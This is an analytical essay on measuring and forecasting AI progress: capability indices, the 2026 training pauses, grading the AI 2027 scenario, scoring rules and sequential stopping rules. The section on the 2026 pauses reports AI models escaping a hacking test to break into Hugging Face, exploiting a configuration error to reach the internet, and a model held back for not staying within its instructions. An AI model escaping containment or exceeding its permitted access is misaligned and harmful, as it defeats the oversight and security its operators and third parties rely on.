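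In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports figures for pretraining alone, using the log-perplexity (pretraining loss) of the company's models on a fixed set of data. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has fallen below 0.8 for the latest models. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period the ECI rose from 126 to 153. Written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its log-perplexity, so this series doesn't measure how the frontier caught up.

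The loss then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, which fits Transformer's 2025 account of a pause in scaling rather than a halt. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Training a model 100 times larger would have used around half of them for three months. On this account, the long flat stretch in pretraining was partly due to a wait for hardware.

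The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement artefact. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has raised this concern, and thezvi mentions a possible cause, which is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) after GPT-4. If the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information, so a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss per token about 5% higher. An improvement from 0.96 to 0.91 would then look like no change from GPT-4. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

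### An unfinished wait as evidence

On 1 February 2024, GPT-4 had led for 324 days, and an analyst knew only that the full wait for a better model would be longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as they do when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study. Survival analysis uses censored observations without treating the wait as over.

In the simplest version, records arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the average gap between them is m, then

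P(wait longer than t) = e^(−t/m)

Suppose a slowdown would double the average gap to 2m. A wait of t is then e^(t/2m) times as likely with a slowdown as without one. Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a probability of a slowdown. The table uses a prior probability of 20% and a wait of 352 days.

| Normal average gap | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 52 days | 30 | 88% |
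| 6 months | 2.6 | 40% |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 29% |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 24% |

How strongly a year without a new record suggests a broken trend depends on how often records normally come. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the average time between records was 52 days, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median lead of about seven weeks. An analyst in early 2024 couldn't have known those figures. Nearly three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, so a year without a successor was ordinary by that standard.

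Even with the right average, the simple formula treats all leads alike. A model far above the trend should lead for longer because its rivals need a larger gain to pass it. At 6.4 points a year, the trend took half a year just to reach GPT-4's score. The second-longest lead, just over three months, was o1's, and o1 was also above its trend line. A long wait for a new record may end with a large gain, so fewer records don't necessarily mean slower growth.

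Unfinished waits also affect the estimate of the average gap. On 1 September 2026, the date of Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 had led for 84 days. The 16 completed leads since Claude 3 Opus lasted 831 days in total. Survival analysis adds the 84 days to the total without counting another record, which gives an average of 915/16, or about 57 days. Epoch AI also needs results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model, so part of any current wait may be the time needed to test a model that is already out.

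### What happened around the 2026 pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded in August by pausing some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models intended for release, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the model led on several benchmarks in mathematics, computer use and professional work.

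A second pause began that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and that it fixed the flaws they found. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

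OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of its instructions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months later. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work and 9 percentage points on a scientific one, at less than a third of the cost. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release to 17 November, about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year, before any of the pauses, was also 11 weeks.

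Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the model topped another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

So neither company stopped releasing better models. That rules out a long halt, but the pauses may still have slowed progress, since nobody knows what the companies would have released without them. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also differed from pausing training, because it removed a possible point from the public series without making the model less capable.

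### Modelling a known cause

An analyst who knows when a disturbance happened doesn't have to search for a breakpoint. Intervention analysis, which the statisticians George Box and George Tiao introduced in 1975, adds the known cause to the trend equation:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + effectₜ + εₜ

The effect is zero before date T. From then on it has one of three basic shapes, and a pause could produce any of them.

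| Effect | Formula from T on | Gap to the old line | How a pause could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | ω × δ^(t − T), with δ between 0 and 1 | Opens, then closes | Developers make up the postponed work |
| Level shift | ω | Stays constant | The lost time is never recovered |
| Slope change | ω × (t − T) | Keeps growing | All later work proceeds more slowly |

T is the date when the first affected model comes out, not the date of the pause, because a model released a week after a pause may have finished training before it. The analyst should choose the lag between the pause and T beforehand, based on how long training and testing take.

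OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for that time and nobody made it up, the ECI line, which rises by 14 points a year, would be 1 point lower from then on. The actual loss was probably smaller, because smaller runs continued in August and other companies can set records too. Even a full point would be very hard to detect. If another 13 records were set over the next 21 months, with the same scatter as the last 13 and an unchanged slope, the standard error of the estimated level shift would still be about 1 point. A test at the 5% level would then detect a 1-point loss only about one time in six. A pause would have to set progress back by about ten weeks for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

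Epoch AI's projection, based on records up to June 2026, leads to a similar conclusion. It gives a score of 168.2 for a record set on 17 November, with a 90% range from 164.6 to 174.3. A 1-point loss from the 25 lost days would be small compared with a range almost 10 points wide, so a score inside the range wouldn't show that the pauses had no effect. A score below the range would need a larger cause than the lost days.

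Companies pause training when their models turn out to be unexpectedly capable of something dangerous, so a pause may tend to follow an unusually strong model. The next few models would then look disappointing even if the pause hadn't slowed progress, for the same reason that progress seemed to stop after GPT-4.

### When slower inputs change the slope

A pause removes a fixed amount of time, but a lasting fall in the growth of compute would slow everything that follows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, which gives

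horizon growth = e × (training compute growth + algorithm growth)

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. In the long run their growth rate is a fixed multiple, λ/β, of the growth in that compute. If training and experiments both grow at a rate g,

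horizon growth = e × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving g therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, a slope ratio of 0.5.

Whitfill and colleagues took g from OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one week about two years later than on the old trend, and one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend, because more of the growth required to get there falls in the slow period.

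In the same model, a permanent loss of compute need not change the slope. According to Profile, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. With total compute fixed, training would get at most 17% less. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months, so a 17% loss would delay progress by about eight weeks. That is more than twice the length of the two pauses combined, but it is still a level shift. Monitoring would change the slope only if its share of compute kept rising.

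The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. When they allowed e to fall with compute, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

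Another assumption is that compute, not researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still lower horizon growth by about 45%. But the forecast would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves and improve algorithms quickly without more compute, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude.

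The acceleration since 2024 is a more immediate problem for the derivation, which requires both compute and the time horizon to have grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If growth in the horizon sped up while growth in compute did not, as METR's later estimates suggest, the two growth rates aren't simply proportional. A faster trend would also reach the one-week and one-month horizons earlier, possibly before compute growth slows, which would shorten the delays.

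If OpenAI's compute growth slows as projected, analysts can test the model's prediction that the time horizon's growth rate will fall by the same proportion after a lag. Before 2028, they can write down the expected slope ratio and lag, and they can treat the date of the compute slowdown as known instead of searching the horizon data for a breakpoint.

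## AI 2027 and forecasts graded against events

The projections in the earlier sections each follow one measured series. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to test because it makes many claims at once. In it, a fictional American company's AI systems automate its coding by early 2027, then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario also gives figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, and describes how governments react. Even a very good scenario is likely to get some of this wrong, because 20 independent claims that each have a 90% chance of being right have only a 12% chance of all being right.

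The AI 2027 authors thought events would probably move more slowly than in their scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which leaves about a one-in-five chance of events moving faster. Progress slower than the scenario therefore does not necessarily mean their forecasts were wrong.

### The pace ratio

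In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, compare the scenario with events using a pace ratio, which is the progress made since the scenario's publication divided by the progress predicted. A ratio of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the predicted rise was from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the ratio was 2.5/13, or 0.19.

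| Component | Predicted for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| 80% time horizon, curve as first published | On the curve | 0.66 of the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, corrected curve | On the curve | 1.04 of the predicted pace |

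Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the 15 predictions into categories, then combined the categories to get 58% to 66%, depending on the method. They reported roughly 65%. Combining the predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, largely because seven of them were about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they are less sure what a given amount of compute will achieve than how much compute there will be. Their reason is sensible, but the choice lowered the result by 10 to 20 points.

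The lowest-scoring category, at 17%, was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. One of the authors explains in a comment on Second Thoughts that the score is so low mainly because they later lowered their estimate of the starting point. They wrote the scenario before seeing a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and they overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the value they had originally assumed for the beginning, so progress measured from the original starting point was close to zero, though they believe uplift rose considerably during the year. Much of the miss was therefore in the trend's level rather than its slope.

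In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note estimating the pace at about 75% based on newer data. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they had also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and had split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Removing a component with a ratio of 0.19 raises the average even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. The three values therefore don't form a consistent series, and the increase is weak evidence that progress sped up.

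### A late start or a slower pace

The ratio also can't distinguish a one-off delay from a lasting shortfall in speed, because it covers the whole period since publication. At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, a ratio of 0.65 meant that events were about three months behind the scenario. If events had then moved exactly at the scenario's pace, they would still have been three months behind in mid-August 2026, but the ratio would have risen to 0.81, close to the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues reported.

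A ratio for the latest interval alone would be more informative. If the reported ratio means scenario months completed per calendar month, its values of 0.65 at the end of 2025 and 0.8 in August imply a pace of about 1 between those dates. The August range of 0.7 to 0.9 implies a pace of about 0.8 to 1.2. Later updates could include this interval ratio if the components stayed fixed.

Vague wording also adds uncertainty. In a discussion of *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a co-author admits that he never defined "mid 2025". He meant the end of August, but accepts that the middle of the period is also a natural reading. This early in a scenario, a difference of two months changes the ratio a lot.

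Lifland and colleagues grade the non-numerical claims separately. They found the early 2026 section on coding automation very accurate but considered the mid-2026 section less so. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as far as they knew, and the leading companies were not secure against their own AI agents. Ratios don't measure whether predicted political events happen, so a scenario can score 80% on its figures while its other predictions are failing.

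### What would refute the scenario

In AI 2027, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives 33 months after publication. If real progress has a constant pace ratio r, meaning it runs at r times the scenario's speed, these milestones arrive 21/r and 33/r months after publication.

| Pace ratio | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
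|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.5 | October 2028 | October 2030 |

A ratio below 0.64 (21/33) sustained until the end of 2027 would refute the claim that coding automation arrives during 2027. If the ratio for August 2026 is 0.8, the pace would have to stay below about 0.5 for the remaining 16 months to refute the same claim. The claim that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 is much easier to refute, because any ratio below 1 over the whole period is enough.

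The AI 2027 team writes a detailed trajectory, later checks whether events are "roughly on track", and then stretches or compresses the remaining timeline. The team has not set a threshold for deciding when events have departed from the trajectory. Lifland and Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

Rescaling the dates is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it makes the scenario hard to refute, since almost any path on which AI improves matches a slower version of it. A better test would target the scenario's central mechanism, in which AI systems automate coding, which speeds up AI research and accelerates progress. If companies automated their coding and progress continued at its old rate for a year or two, the mechanism would have failed, whatever the pace ratio was.

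### Task lengths on real research work

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that the forecasts already fail when compared with real work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He used data OpenAI had just released on how often its agents completed research tasks of different lengths. Google published a similar chart for one period, and OpenAI updated its figures in November.

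In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these to calculate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's benchmark using ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The original AI 2027 curve is more than 100 times too high by this standard, and Naam finds the gap is growing.

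The growth rate depends heavily on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the midpoints of these two bands puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 130 in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are weakly supported, because the curve is fitted to only two bands and the 80% values lie well below both. But the calculation shows how agents can improve quickly on long tasks while their 80% horizon barely moves, if some failures have little to do with task length.

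OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If these were the only two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would raise overall success from 36% to 47% with no change in ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes researchers giving agents more complex work during the year, which would instead hide some of the improvement.

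The benchmark and the company data measure different quantities. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist may finish up to ten times faster. If the company data count specialists' time, that difference alone could reduce his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about 3-fold and 4-fold, or about two doublings. METR's tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, including that a computer can score every task, that no task involves other agents, and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

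AI 2027 drew its curve on METR's scale, so data on another scale can't refute it. On METR's scale, the corrected curve was on schedule at the end of 2025. Naam's data are better evidence against the step from a benchmark horizon to the automation of a real company. A constant gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work would delay that automation by a fixed number of doublings, whereas a growing gap would mean a lower slope on real work.

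The AI 2027 forecasters had partly conceded this point before Naam wrote, and he credits them with having warned of a gap between benchmark and real-world times. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their older method had a huge weakness, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they gave more weight to uplift instead. Their next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), moved further from Naam's position. Published in November, it used METR's findings at Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule. The update came out eight days before OpenAI's November figures, so it doesn't take them into account.

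Both sides could be right, since they measure different things. A researcher who corrects an agent halfway through a task may save hours, but the task still counts as a failure in a table of unaided successes. The OpenAI data therefore constrain estimates of how soon AI could replace researchers more than estimates of how much it helps them now.

### The probability given to what happened

Unlike a scenario, which describes one path, a probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every possible outcome. In August, Lifland and colleagues each published a probabilistic forecast for the automated coder, defined as an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

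| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that no automated coder would exist in April 2030, so that outcome would be evidence against his forecast. An equally severe test of Lifland's forecast won't be possible until 2070. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause would leave them untested. The milestone itself is hard to check because it depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* addresses a similar problem by rewriting a loosely worded prediction so that events can prove it true or false.

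A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q. The logarithmic score, −ln p for the outcome that occurred, has the same property but punishes confident mistakes much more. Giving 1% instead of 10% to what happened costs an extra 2.3 points, and giving it 0% costs an infinite number.

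One event rarely shows which of two reasonable forecasters is more accurate. In November, all the AI Futures forecasters thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50%. If those views mean 60% and 45%, its arrival in 2027 would favour the AI Futures forecasters by a factor of only 1.33, and its failure to arrive that year would favour Zvi by a factor of 1.38.

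Surprising outcomes are more informative than expected ones. Less than three months before Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated the 1.7-fold speed-up, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave a speed-up that large in November a probability of less than 4%. They took this as a sign of a fault in the model and began looking for it. That was the right response, although the 1.7-fold figure is itself an uncertain estimate, and a forecaster who makes 25 independent forecasts should expect about one surprise this unlikely by chance.

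### Calibration over many questions

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. For numerical forecasts, about half of the outcomes should fall above the forecast's median and about 80% between its 10th and 90th percentiles. Checking this takes many questions. If 11 of 20 events forecast at 70% happen, the observed rate of 55% is only 1.5 standard errors below the forecast, but the same rate over 100 events is 3.3 standard errors below it.

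Questions about AI also tend to resolve together, because one strong model can raise many scores. If the errors on 50 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the questions carry as much information as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 5, independent ones.

A hit rate can't measure calibration unless the predictions came with probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be poor if its authors had considered the predictions nearly certain, but impressive if they had considered them unlikely.

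One missed median proves little. Suppose a panel of experts has a median forecast of 15% for the best score on a programming benchmark, and the observed score is 30%. If the benchmark's maintainers replaced some problems after the survey, part of the gap may come from the new problems. Even if the problems stayed the same, a score above the median should occur half the time. How surprising 30% is depends on the range around the median. If the experts' 90th percentile was 35%, the result was within their expectations, but if it was 18%, they were badly overconfident.

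A consistent pattern of misses would be more serious than a single miss. By chance, ten independent outcomes would all fall on the same side of their forecast medians only 0.2% of the time. The record for 2025 is more mixed. In the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

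### Grading the forecast as first published

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, and graders should keep the old versions. Forecasts from the AI 2027 team moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August it was November 2027. If the milestone arrives in late 2027, the August forecast will look excellent and the one from the turn of the year will be two years too late. Graders should score each forecast separately and weight it by how far ahead it looked, because an event is easier to predict from one year away than from two.

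The 80% time-horizon curve originally published with AI 2027 contained a mistake. Actual growth was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted and 1.04 times as fast as the corrected curve predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both ratios, which lets readers judge the model as well as the forecast. The grade for the published forecast is still 0.66, because people who relied on the chart in 2025 saw only the faster curve.

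## Testing after every release: stopping rules

Forecasters usually test a trend more than once. The AI 2027 team regrades its scenario every few months, and analysts refit the ECI and METR's time horizon after many major releases. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, so a 5% test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the analyst runs it once, on a date fixed beforehand.

### How false alarms accumulate

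Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because doctors want to end a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the false alarm rates for a 5% test that researchers repeat at equal intervals on accumulating data:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
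| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

New records on the ECI have come every 52 days on average since early 2024, so an analyst who retested after each one would reach 20 looks in less than three years. The rates rise more slowly than they would for independent tests, but they keep rising. The test statistic after n observations is

zₙ = Sₙ / (σ√n)

where Sₙ is the sum of the residuals and σ is their standard deviation. If the trend still holds, zₙ has a 5% chance of lying beyond ±1.96 at any one look. But it wanders as data arrive, and given enough time it will cross any fixed limit. As Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out, an analyst who reruns an ordinary break test on each new observation will eventually find a nonexistent break with probability one.

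People can do this without intending to deceive anyone. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes a psychologist whose team checked for an effect after about 25 subjects, then after 10 more, 7 more and 5 more. She recalled that it seemed like saving money at the time. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant. An AI analyst who waits for one more model before announcing a slowdown does the same thing.

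### Dividing the error among planned looks

An analyst who fixes the number of looks in advance can make each test strict enough to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same p-value threshold at every look, which is 0.0294 for two looks, 0.0158 for five and 0.0106 for ten.

The statisticians O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that are very strict at first and relax later. At look k of K, the analyst declares an effect if

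|z| ≥ c√(K/k)

For five looks, c is about 2.04. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, lists the corresponding P-value thresholds as 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417. The last threshold is close to the 0.05 of a single test, so the earlier looks reduce power by almost nothing. With Pocock's constant threshold, five looks reduce a trial's power from 80% to 72% unless the researchers enrol more patients.

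Skovlund applied both rules to a breast cancer trial with 350 patients, as if its researchers had planned to analyze the data three times. After four years the P value was 0.0114. The trial would have stopped under Pocock's threshold of 0.022 but continued under the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 0.0006. After seven years the P value was 0.0001, and the trial would have stopped under O'Brien–Fleming too. Skovlund generally prefers O'Brien–Fleming for survival data, because an early difference may not last. The same reasoning applies to AI trends, where a short delay can look like a lasting slowdown.

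Both rules tolerate some variation in the timing of the looks, but the analyst has to know how many there will be, and nobody knows how many record-setting models will come out next year. The analyst can avoid this problem by testing on fixed calendar dates instead of after releases. Another solution is an alpha-spending function, which specifies how much of the 5% the analyst may use up by each point in the study.

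### A monitoring plan for a capability index

Suppose a forecaster projects that an index like the ECI will rise by 15 points a year, and wants to know soon if growth has halved to 7.5. The expected quarterly gain is 3.75 points under the null hypothesis and 1.875 under the alternative, and the forecaster records the actual gain each quarter. Assume that these gains are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, which makes the index a random walk with drift. The forecaster accepts a false alarm rate α of 5% and a 10% chance β of missing a halving (90% power).

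Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a rule for collecting data until the evidence is strong enough to choose. Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed gains are under the alternative than under the null. Its logarithm starts at zero, and each quarter's gain g adds

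λ = [(μ₀ − μ₁)/σ²] × [(μ₀ + μ₁)/2 − g] = 0.469 × (2.81 − g)

where μ₀ is 3.75 and μ₁ is 1.875. A gain below 2.81 points, halfway between the two expected values, counts as evidence for a slowdown, and a larger gain counts against it. The forecaster stops when the running total reaches one of two bounds:

upper bound = ln[(1 − β)/α] = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

lower bound = ln[β/(1 − α)] = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

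The forecaster concludes that growth has halved if the test reaches the upper bound, and that the old trend holds if it reaches the lower bound. Between the bounds, the forecaster waits for another quarter. The next table shows six invented quarters, with P values from an ordinary two-sided test of the gains so far against 3.75 points a quarter.

| Quarter | Gain | P value | O'Brien–Fleming threshold, five looks | Log likelihood ratio |
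|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.000005 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.0013 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0085 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.0228 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.0417 | 2.37 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.008 | none | 3.46 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule signals a slowdown in the fifth quarter, and Wald's test signals one in the sixth. With Pocock's threshold of 0.0158, the result would still be inconclusive after five looks. Stopping first in this example doesn't make the O'Brien–Fleming rule better, because a plan that ends after five quarters would detect a halving only about half the time, whereas Wald's test continues until it reaches a conclusion.

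If growth has halved, λ averages 0.439 a quarter. Dividing the average final value of the log ratio by this figure gives the average detection delay:

(0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25) / 0.439 = 5.4 quarters

A single one-sided test with the same error rates would need ten quarters of data. The formula somewhat underestimates the average delay because it assumes the log ratio lands exactly on a bound. In practice the ratio overshoots, as it did in the sixth quarter. Correcting for the overshoot raises the average delay to about seven quarters, lowers the false alarm rate to about 3% and raises the power to about 94%.

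If growth stops completely, the log ratio rises by 1.32 a quarter on average and reaches the upper bound in about 2.2 quarters. A test with zero growth as the alternative would take about 1.4 quarters by the same formula. These figures are especially rough, because a single quarter can carry the log ratio far past the bound. With the correction for overshoot, both tests take between two and three quarters.

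### When the break comes later

Wald's test assumes that one growth rate has applied since monitoring began. If the index instead keeps its old pace for two years and then slows, a forecaster who has kept adding up λ without stopping at the lower bound would have a log ratio of about −3.5 when the slowdown begins. The log ratio would then take about eight quarters of slow growth just to return to zero.

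The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + λₜ)

Strong quarters in the past therefore can't hide a later slowdown. The forecaster raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. The chart compares each observation with a reference value. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), gives the best reference value as halfway between the old mean and the new one, which is the 2.81 points in the formula for λ. For a given average time between false alarms, a chart built this way detects a change of the chosen size with the shortest average delay.

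A CUSUM doesn't limit the total chance of a false alarm, because it runs until it gives one. It controls the average time until that happens. For the index, a standard approximation that allows for overshoot gives these values:

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 years | 3.6 quarters |
| 2.0 | 10 years | 4.8 quarters |
| 2.9 | 28 years | 6.8 quarters |
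| 4.1 | 100 years | 9.6 quarters |

Even if false alarms are 28 years apart on average, the chance of one within the first ten years is about 30%, because they come at irregular intervals. The forecaster could instead limit the total chance of ever getting a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that such methods often take longer to detect a real change.

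### Monitoring without an end date

Chu and colleagues designed such a method for economic data. The analyst first estimates the trend from a historical sample of m observations, then forecasts each new observation from all the earlier ones and adds up the standardized forecast errors. In a common form of the test, the analyst declares a break when the absolute value of this sum exceeds

√(n × [7.78 + ln(n/m)])

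where n is the total number of observations so far. This boundary grows just fast enough to keep the total false alarm rate near 5% in large samples, however long the monitoring lasts. It doesn't require an assumed size for the break. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the detection time depends on the size of the change, the noise and when the break happens.

The method is a poor fit for a short AI series. After a break, it re-estimates its forecasts from data that increasingly include the slower quarters, so the forecast errors shrink. With eight quarters of history and the noise assumed above, the average sum would never reach the boundary after a halving. It would need about 20 quarters of history to reach the boundary at all, and even then it would take many years.

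A newer approach treats a test as a series of bets. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each quarter, buys a bet on the next gain at a price that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. The payoff per dollar can be the likelihood ratio for that quarter. Its expected value under the null is exactly 1, because

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

where p(x) is the probability of a gain x under the null and q(x) its probability under the alternative. (For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum.) The bettor reinvests everything each quarter, so the wealth after n quarters, Eₙ, is the product of the ratios. This wealth is a simple example of an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops.

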